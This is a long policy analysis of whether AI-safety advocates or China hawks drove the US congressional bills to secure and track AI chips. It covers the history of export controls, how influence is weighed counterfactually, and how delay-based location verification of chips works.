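# AI safety advocates, China hawks and the origins of the congressional chip security bills

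## The bills, the two camps and how influence is judged

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to control where advanced AI chips go. The Chip Security Act would require chips sold abroad to include some means of verifying that they are still where they should be. The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have made chipmakers serve US buyers before buyers in China and certain other countries. Some supporters of these bills want to keep China behind the United States, while others worry mainly about what advanced AI could do to everyone. Did this second group change the bills or their chances of becoming law, or did it join a cause the first group was already pushing?

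Neither bill is law. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators later removed it amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, a successor to GAIN, into the next defense bill, according to anonymous sources discussing private talks in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill.

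### Chips, licences and the agency in charge

A chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and has billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. An AI chip is a high-performance processor used to train or run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. This suits AI because training a model largely consists of repeating the same simple arithmetic over enormous tables of numbers.

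The bills cover only AI chips above the performance limits in US export rules, so their reach depends on where those limits are set. In October 2022 the government restricted two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then made versions for China with a slower link between chips, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put them just under the limit. The government closed that gap in 2023, partly by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, performance per unit of chip area). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces these changes through several generations of chips.

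Export controls are rules under which certain goods may go abroad only with a government licence, or not at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them for AI chips. It issues licences and has its own special agents, according to the department's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination and the buyer. BIS then considers the parties to the sale and the risk that the chips will end up in China or be used to develop military systems or advanced AI, according to a law firm's briefing republished on Mondaq. The rules still apply after delivery, so a company in a third country can break them by reselling a chip. Criminal penalties run to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

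The government grants a licence based on what the exporter and buyer have told it, and the licence does not by itself show BIS where a chip is a year later. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip, by smuggling or otherwise, to a place or user that its licence does not allow. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its licence says it should be.

### How a bill rides on the defense bill

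The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and it did so again that December. Members with a bill that might never get its own vote therefore try to attach it to the NDAA. The attempt can succeed or fail at four points.

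The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each write a text in meetings where members propose and vote on changes. The Senate committee does most of this behind closed doors. But export controls belong to other committees, chiefly Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. When a member's amendment touches another committee's business, the House armed services committee usually asks the member for a letter in which the other committee's chair waives the right to review it. A chair who objects can stop a chip provision early by withholding the letter.

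In the Senate, the leaders of the armed services committee can also combine many senators' proposals into one manager's amendment (or managers' package). According to the Congressional Research Service, they put the text of 93 amendments into a single package for the 2025 bill, then used that package and the committee's text as the basis for talks with the House. A provision in the package is part of the negotiation even if senators never debate it. The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act entered the Senate's 2027 bill this way, as did the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

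The NDAA then goes to the floor, where the full House votes under a rule that lists which amendments members may offer, and the Senate usually works by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objects. Floor votes on the NDAA are weak evidence of support for any one rider. The Senate passed its 2026 bill by 77 to 20 after adopting a large substitute amendment by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). GAIN was in that bill, but the 77 senators were voting on the whole defense bill. The House passed the 2027 bill by 216 to 212 in July 2026, and the Senate had by then failed, 50 to 46, to get the votes to open debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, still had only the Senate committee's text to compare with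 the House bill.

Finally, the two chambers must agree on identical text. Formally a conference committee does this, but for the 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 bills the armed services leaders negotiated a deal themselves. The 2026 deal came out on 8 December 2025. The House approved it two days later, the Senate accepted it unchanged on 17 December, and President Trump signed it the next day. Almost everything that affects a rider happens before such a deal is released. Eastland notes that the White House also usually lobbies for last changes before then, which makes sense, because a later veto would have serious downsides. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the defense money and so will have to sign almost anything in the bill.

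A chip provision depends more on the consent of perhaps a dozen people than on majority support among the public or even in Congress. Influence on those people or their staff is hard to see from outside.

### China hawks and safety advocates

In this report, a China hawk is a legislator, official or analyst whose main reason for restricting chips is rivalry with China. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, is a clear example, and Bloomberg Law calls him one in the headline of *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, presented the House version of GAIN as an "America First Chip Policy" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). The group also includes Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the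 Chip Security Act; Representative Brian Mast, who wrote the House AI OVERWATCH Act; and Senator Pete Ricketts.

Export-control officials mostly share the hawks' reasons, though not always their conclusions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS guiding principles* name US security as the agency's paramount concern. Since 2018 the government has said that it wants to slow China's progress in advanced chips and keep them from the Chinese military. Yet in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. Some of the worry about misuse was also already part of the official case for controls. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), which covers the H200 decision, cites the value of AI chips to both US adversaries and "malicious actors" when explaining why Washington controls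 them.

A safety advocate is a person or group whose main reason for restricting or tracking chips is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. The clearest example is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* describes the goal as getting the benefits of AI while "minimizing its global-scale risks". The group wants stronger enforcement by BIS, a registry of cutting-edge chips, and hardware that makes a chip unusable in an unauthorized country.

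Someone who fears AI in general would have a reason to support chip location checks even if China were not a rival. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of AI chips, which are physical objects that a government can count. Compute governance is the use of control over these chips and data centers to monitor or limit AI development. A government that knows where the chips are could enforce a limit on dangerous training, or check whether another country was keeping to an agreed limit.

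The two motives are less likely to lead to the same position on the GAIN AI Act. Priority access (the rule that US buyers come first) sends more chips to US companies, which will use many of them to build more capable AI. China hawks should like that, but safety advocates should like it only if they also believe the world is safer when US companies stay ahead, and they disagree among themselves about that.

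### The mixed cases

Sorting people by motive works, except for those who probably did much of the detailed work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Institute for Progress are research organizations that advise on technology policy. Their analysts can work on both competition with China and the dangers of AI, sometimes in the same paper. We can't tell from an analyst's job at RAND which worry came first, and the analyst may not have ranked them.

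Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, co-sponsors the Chip Security Act with the Republican Bill Huizenga. He may be motivated by interest in the technical problem, concern about China, concern about AI risk, or all three. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as concerned above all with safety, but it also buys AI chips in bulk and competes with Chinese developers, so it would have commercial reasons to support priority access even if nobody there worried about AI.

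Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) could fall into either camp, depending on the sorting rule. It campaigns for safeguards on AI, and it endorsed the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. Its president, Brad Carson, argued for them by saying that America's lead in AI is at risk if China gets the best chips, as quoted by Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. That statement would make ARI a China hawk, but given the rest of its work, it looks much more like a safety group that has picked the argument most likely to persuade a Republican Congress. The CAIS Action Fund's priorities page similarly begins its discussion of chips with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

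How these people and groups are classified can decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. If the think tanks, Foster, Anthropic and ARI count as safety advocates, any research, sponsorship or lobbying they did counts as safety influence. If they count as national-security people or businesses, that leaves only a handful of openly safety-minded groups with much less access. I think it is better to leave the mixed cases unsorted and ask how the answer changes when they are moved between camps. If it reverses, the dispute is at least as much about labels as about what happened in Congress.

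### Five things an actor can contribute

"Influence" can also mean several different kinds of help. An actor may supply the idea for a bill, evidence of a problem, the bill's text, or votes, or may affect its timing.

An actor can have great influence by originating the idea of checking a chip's location, yet play no part in Congress. Evidence of a problem is a separate contribution, since without it a senator may know of the idea for years and see no need for it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats Cotton's bill as a response to chip diversion, citing allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If that account is right, whoever documented smuggling did at least as much for the bill as whoever thought of location checks.

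A small actor might have the most effect on a bill's text, because a few words can change what a law does. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 counts periodic on-site audits as one of several acceptable "chip security mechanisms". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that predictable audits give a smuggler time to move things, and that the deadlines have grown since the 2025 version. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and that explanation is a guess, but showing a safety group's influence would require the same kind of evidence, a change between two drafts and some reason to connect the group with it. Even then, it can be hard to tell who was responsible. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) credits the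 White House with adding language to the AI OVERWATCH Act on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centers. Eastland describes provisions on the same subject as language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, and the two accounts may both be true.

Winning votes for an NDAA rider mostly means getting the consent of leaders and committee chairs. Timing can be outside everyone's control. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal strengthened a bipartisan push to put chip restrictions in the defense bill. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* goes further and says the bills were stalled for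 more than a year until the scandal. "Stalled" seems a bit strong, given the House committee's approval in March. Neither camp arranged the scandal, but advocates could have a bill ready when it came.

### Counterfactual impact

The useful comparison is with a world in which the actor is missing. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given actor. For a bill, it can be written like this:

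*impact = (chance of enactment with the actor − chance of enactment without the actor) + any change in content*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a bill has a 60% chance of becoming law with an advocacy group's work and a 55% chance without it. The group has added 5 percentage points, so crediting it with the whole 60% would overstate its effect by a factor of 12.

To include the change in the bill's content, we need a common scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supporter would value the law at 100 points without the group's edits and 110 with them. The expected value is then 0.60 × 110 = 66 with the group and 0.55 × 100 = 55 without it, so the group adds 11 points. Of these, 5 come from the better chance of passage and 6 from the better text. A group can therefore matter through drafting even if it barely changes the chance of passage. It can also hurt its own cause if it wins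 a stricter clause that drives away a supporter the bill needs.

The 55% is hard to estimate because it depends on what others would have done in the group's absence. Replaceability means that someone else would have done the same work. Suppose the bill would have a 60% chance with the work done and a 40% chance if nobody did it, and there was a 75% chance that another group would have stepped in and done it equally well. The chance without the original group is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Ignoring the possible replacement would make the group appear to have added 20 percentage points when it added 5.

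How replaceable an actor is depends on the work. Another organization can sign a letter of support within a day. It is presumably harder to find someone who understands both chip firmware and export law and has the trust of a senator's staff. A replacement may also come late, which matters if Congress has only one good opportunity a year. The test also applies to the hawks. If Cotton had not introduced a location bill, another senator worried about smuggling might have.

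Impacts measured this way can add up to more than 100%. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the chip bills needed in December 2026. If he had refused, they would probably have stayed out of the defense bill, so by this measure he gets nearly all the credit. But so does each of the leaders who had to agree before him. Evidence that hawks were indispensable therefore doesn't show that safety advocates made no difference.

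### Why the easy evidence is weak

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. To judge the influence of his group, or of safety advocates generally, we would also need to know the measures' chances without them, which his estimate doesn't cover.

Endorsements do not establish influence. They take little effort, and groups like to endorse bills that are already moving. ARI's statement came out after news that the three bills would be in the Senate manager's amendment, so it cannot have put them there, though earlier private lobbying might have helped. Testimony can also come too late to explain a bill's origin. Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that on 25 June 2025 a representative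 of an advocacy group urged the House China committee to support the Chip Security Act. Cotton had introduced the bill in May, so the testimony could have won support for it but could not have given him the idea.

Groups that claim credit for a law have reason to impress donors, as legislators do to impress voters. Both also tend to know their own efforts far better than anyone else's, so even an honest account can leave out people who would have done the same work in their place. A dated draft or a staff member's account of who sent which paragraph would be much stronger evidence.

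Opponents have the opposite incentive, but that does not make them more reliable. In January 2026 the activist Laura Loomer called the AI OVERWATCH Act "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", and Mast dismissed her criticism as Nvidia's talking points. Each was trying to discredit a position by tying it to an unpopular interest. Such accusations may still mention a payment, a meeting or a job that readers can check, but a link between two organizations does not by itself show that anyone's influence changed a clause or a vote.

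Better evidence would be a provision that only one camp had much reason to want. For instance, a requirement to keep track of AI chips inside the United States would point towards safety advocates, because rivalry with China gives little reason for it. Location checks on exported chips do not show which camp had influence, since both have good reasons to want them.

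## Chip controls and anti-smuggling work before the bills

By the time Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, the US government had spent six years trying to keep advanced chips and chipmaking technology from Chinese companies. China hawks and export-control officials did most of this work, and they would probably have continued even if nobody had lobbied Congress about the dangers of AI. Any influence safety advocates had in 2025 added to this existing effort. But several of the officials who designed the main controls in 2022 came from a think tank funded by a foundation whose concerns include global catastrophes.

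### From Huawei to the October 2022 rule

In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that cannot receive US technology without a licence. This hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, Gregory Allen of CSIS explained that suppliers had argued that goods not shipped from the US were not US exports. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. This let the Commerce Department stop TSMC, in Taiwan, from selling chips to Huawei. The department also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List, and the administration pressed the Netherlands to hold back the most advanced machines made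 by the Dutch company ASML.

None of this required a view about the dangers of AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces the change in US policy toward China to the 2017 National Security Strategy, the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2019 then barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, so Congress was using the NDAA for measures against Chinese technology well before the chip bills.

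President Biden's officials applied these tools to China as a whole. According to The Wire China, they were told as early as the transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment, and the plan later grew to cover AI chips. Biden wanted the controls to be narrow ("use a scalpel"), but on technological competition with China in general he told his team to "go for the jugular". He had approved the controls by early 2022. Nvidia was then about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

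In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China answered with missile launches and large air and naval exercises around the island. A former official said this created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way. Also in August, the administration told Nvidia it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and BIS issued the general rule on 7 October.

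BIS explained the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems for jamming and electronic warfare, run calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. BIS would therefore refuse most licence applications by default. The document mentions AI repeatedly, but always as something that makes the Chinese military or police more effective, and none of its stated reasons concerns AI systems that their own developers cannot control.

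Officials were also already worried about losing track of goods after export. On the day of the rule, BIS announced a new policy on end-use checks, in which its staff verify that a foreign buyer is what it claims to be. If a government had not allowed a check within 60 days, BIS would put the buyer on its Unverified List, and after a further 60-day process it could move the buyer to the Entity List. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, tied the policy to the risk of diversion in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The policy came more than two years before Cotton's bill and dealt with the same problem that location verification is supposed to solve.

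### The 2023 rules and third countries

The 2023 rules are best known for banning the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Officials argued for months about where to set the new limit. The Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, one of those slower chips, but the White House and the other three agencies involved overruled it, a person familiar with the talks told The Wire China.

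The measures against evasion matter more for the later bills. BIS set them out in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A Chinese company could previously have bought chips through a subsidiary in another country. BIS closed that route by requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

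BIS also began requiring licences for exports to a further group of countries, though it said it expected to approve them. It said it was responding to reports that countries of concern had used third countries to get restricted items, and that it wanted more visibility. Exporters applying for a licence had to tell the government who was buying, which made the requirement a sort of location tracking on paper.

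The official reasons for the controls also began to focus more on AI itself. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, and that China wanted such models to overtake the US military. The law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) interpreted the controls as aimed largely at stopping China from developing "frontier" models, the most capable ones. BIS also asked what to do about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. CSET's comment on the rule described the agency's concern as the training of large "dual-use" models that could help China's military.

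A safety advocate could agree with nearly all of this, since safety advocates also fear the most capable models. But the harm BIS described was a stronger Chinese military.

Republicans in Congress thought BIS was too soft. In 2023 Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review accusing the agency of too often putting companies' commercial interests ahead of national security. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It also responded to news in October 2024 that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, with a separate rule on closer scrutiny of chip factories.

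### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its last big chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials feared that China was buying chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The rule divided countries into three groups. Adversaries, including China and Russia, got no chips, 18 close allies were exempt, and about 120 countries faced caps on how many they could buy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. This part covered only certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights, according to BIS's summary of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

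Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that having more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some will end up in China, but that tighter US limits on exports leave more room for Chinese suppliers.

Members of Congress who worried about China disagreed about the rule. Representative Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the top Democrat on the House China committee, urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with it. Krishnamoorthi said that Beijing wanted the best AI chips for its military and for persecuting the Uyghurs. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that "draconian restrictions" would cede ground to China, and Nvidia attacked the rule too. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) describes the split and reports that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were already sponsoring a bill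 to let the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technology that adversaries wanted.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that month that it "must go", and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

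Cotton introduced his bill in the same month, and the timing makes sense even if it is partly a coincidence. The caps would have limited diversion by limiting how many chips reached risky countries. Without the caps, more chips can go to those countries, so knowing whether they stay there matters more. Sacks wrote that the government must take "aggressive steps" against illegal diversion, and that sales to other countries should depend on reasonable security conditions. Location checks fit that position, so a hawk who had just lost the caps had a good reason to ask for the checks.

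### Enforcement, DeepSeek and the hidden trackers

The case for automatic checks is also stronger if the agency in charge is short of staff. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who work on export-control policy and licence applications, through resignations and cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office. Tens of thousands of applications were stuck. Other parts of the government had lost expertise too. In April Trump fired David Feith, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), after a meeting with Laura Loomer, and the administration later closed Feith's directorate.

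These losses were among staff who write rules and review licences, so they don't show how many agents BIS had to investigate smuggling. Some also came after Cotton had introduced his bill. They could also be a reason to hire more people instead, and a proposed budget, subject to approval by Congress, would have raised BIS funding by 59%. Still, hawks commonly complained before 2025 that BIS was weak, and anyone who agreed could see the appeal of a chip that helps enforce the export controls.

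Evidence of smuggling was growing at the same time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly competitive with OpenAI's, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Either DeepSeek had managed without the restricted chips, which meant the controls might be useless, or it had obtained them despite the controls. In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had evaded US restrictions by buying Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to Phenomenal World.

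The case for the chip bills depended heavily on which explanation was right. A location check might have caught chips that DeepSeek bought through Singapore, but it would do little to slow the next DeepSeek if the company had succeeded without restricted chips. A month before Cotton's bill, Moolenaar's committee had adopted the Singapore explanation, which most favoured the bill. Think tanks were publishing smuggling estimates in the same period, including some that were not concerned with AI risk. Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation wrote a report on chip smuggling in March 2025. He said Nvidia asked him for a meeting within an hour and told him there was no evidence of diversion.

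In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in chip shipments that they thought likely to end up in China (carried by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). They tracked only selected shipments under investigation. According to the version in Harapan Daily, *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, usually in the packaging. The American Bazaar reported that sources thought BIS was probably responsible, perhaps with Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI.

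Reuters could not establish when the practice began or how common it was, but two people described a case from 2024, before the bills. US law enforcement has used trackers this way for decades, though only recently with chips, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Investigators therefore had their own reasons to track chips and a familiar way to do it.

The Chip Security Act would go much further than putting trackers in boxes. Investigators need a suspicion before they use a tracker, and it stops being useful when someone unpacks the server. The bill would cover every chip above the performance limits for as long as the chip is in use. Officials had the same goal before 2025, but their use of trackers doesn't show that they would have asked for a check on the chip itself.

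### Did safety concerns shape the 2022 controls?

People worried about advanced AI arguably helped to build this baseline alongside the China hawks. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden's policy of containing China came partly from concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and from a belief that the first country to build it would gain permanent dominance.

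The evidence about who did the work is good, because The Wire China and Transformer (which relies here on earlier reporting by WIRED) name many of the same people. Jason Matheny led CSET, where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports calling for tighter control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report to Congress in 2021. By then all five had joined the Biden administration, at the NSC or the White House science office. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls, and Allen called CSET and NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government.

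There is also a link to AI safety. Matheny had researched existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSET was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* goes furthest, saying that the 2022 controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET. It ties CSET to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk.

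These people's motives are harder to establish. Jacobin infers CSET's direction from the positions its alumni held and from their earlier writing. But by Jacobin's own description, that writing was about using export rules to hold back China's relative progress in AI, which is the hawks' reason. McGuire told The Wire China that his group had realized there was a "chokepoint" in the chip supply chain and that the government had the tools to "cut the Chinese off". Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, later said the company emphasizes export controls because hardware is America's advantage for the next several years. A safety company may have been choosing an argument that works in Washington, but Chhabra may also believe it, since the administration he had left made much the same argument. Matheny is the best case for the objection,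 and the evidence for it comes mostly from his earlier career.

The dates don't support the objection much either. Biden approved the controls by early 2022. Transformer says that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. This timing fits the 2023 rules and the Diffusion Rule better than the original controls. The article also says that the 2022 controls covered model weights, but in January 2025 BIS described its control on weights as new. The mistake is small, but it makes the government look more concerned with advanced models in 2022 than its rules suggest.

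Many of the people involved also took AGI seriously without being safety advocates. Someone can believe that AI will soon be enormously powerful and conclude mainly that the United States must get it first. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls in these terms, as half of a strategy to push China back while speeding America towards AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that in 2021 and 2022 a general interest in preventing the misuse of AI turned into a focus on China as the country that might misuse it. If this is right, worry about AI contributed to the controls, but by then it had become a reason for rivalry with China.

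Many other reasons for the rule are on record. BIS gave military ones. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) also quotes him describing export controls as a way to "degrade" adversaries' battlefield capabilities. Phenomenal World stresses industrial policy. The pandemic had exposed fragile supply chains, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 to support domestic chipmaking, and rivalry with China made such spending easier to defend.

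The official reasons don't settle why BIS imposed the controls, because it has to justify them on national security or foreign policy grounds. An official who privately feared runaway AI would still have cited military threats such as missiles. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, called the military explanation "a nice lie" and said the controls are really about economic competition. If he is right, the published reasons are misleading, but the real motive was economic rather than a fear of runaway AI.

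The evidence supports a fairly limited version of the objection. People from an institution funded by safety-minded donors did much to design the 2022 controls. There is much less evidence that fear of AI was their main motive, or that the controls would have looked different without that fear.

### What this does to the counterfactual

If the objection is wrong, the hawks' agenda was mostly complete when the bills appeared. It already included the controls, the complaints about BIS, the concern about third countries and a committee report on smuggling. Safety advocates would then get credit only for what they added from 2025 onwards, such as a technical method, a clause or a vote.

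If the objection is right, they made a much larger contribution earlier, because the bills depend on the controls. No one can smuggle a chip past a restriction that doesn't exist. The chance of a location law is therefore:

*chance of a location law = chance that AI chip controls exist × chance of the law, given the controls*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that given the controls, the chance of the law is 50% with safety groups lobbying in 2025 and 48% without them. The controls do exist, so the lobbying added 2 percentage points. Now suppose there was only a 70% chance that other officials would have imposed similar controls if the CSET and NSCAI alumni had never joined the government. Without either the alumni or the later lobbying, the chance of a law would be 0.70 × 0.48, or about 34%. The safety camp therefore added about 16 points if the alumni count as safety advocates, but only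 2 if they count as hawks. The 2025 lobbying itself added 2 points in either case.

The 70% figure might be too high or too low. Trump's officials had already targeted Huawei, SMIC and ASML, and Republicans in Congress wanted more, so further limits on chipmaking equipment were likely under almost any administration. Cutting China off from AI chips was less predictable. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, called it one of the biggest surprises of the 2022 rule. The later bills also depended most on this part of the rule.

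Chhabra and his colleagues could have mattered to the rule even if their worry about AI did not. If they would have written the same rule out of concern about China alone, any views they held on AI risk made no difference to it. Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about AI, could still have made the hawks more effective without changing what they wanted, because its money helped CSET employ people who had a plan ready when Sullivan wanted one.

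## How a chip's location is checked, and who did the research

Most proposals for checking a chip's location depend on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server's message within a few thousandths of a second, it must be fairly close to that server. Engineers call the message a ping and the method ping-based or delay-based location verification. The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method open. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper by the advocacy group ASF and the location-checking company GeoComply, predicts that exporters would mostly use pings.

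GPS is more precise, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and they are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI, cites a demonstration of GPS faking that cost about $200. In another demonstration, University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

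### From a ping to a distance

A trusted server in a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number, and starts a timer. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. The server stops the timer and checks the signature to identify the chip that replied. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

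The signal had to travel to the chip and back in the measured time, which sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

*distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

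IAPS worked through an example using real internet timings. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The reply takes about 9.3 milliseconds, so at fibre speed the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes about 48 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 km, although Shanghai is less than 1,400 km from Osaka. The slower reply no longer rules out China, which gives an investigator a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that the chip is in Shanghai.

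If the check uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo would be about 1,400 km, far enough to include part of north-eastern China, so the chip would fail. IAPS tried this limit on real ping times and thought it might fail more than half of the chips that were where they should be. A landmark in Tokyo would probably fix this case, but each added landmark is another server to run and protect.

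### What defeats the check

A smuggler can easily make a chip reply late, which makes it look farther away, but can't make it reply early, because the chip must receive the random number before signing it. A regulator can therefore set a time limit for each place and treat any chip that misses it as unverified. Added delay is a bigger problem if the regulator wants to pinpoint a chip by combining timings from several servers. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This matters less for export enforcement, which mostly needs to know whether a chip is outside China, an easier question than exactly where it is.

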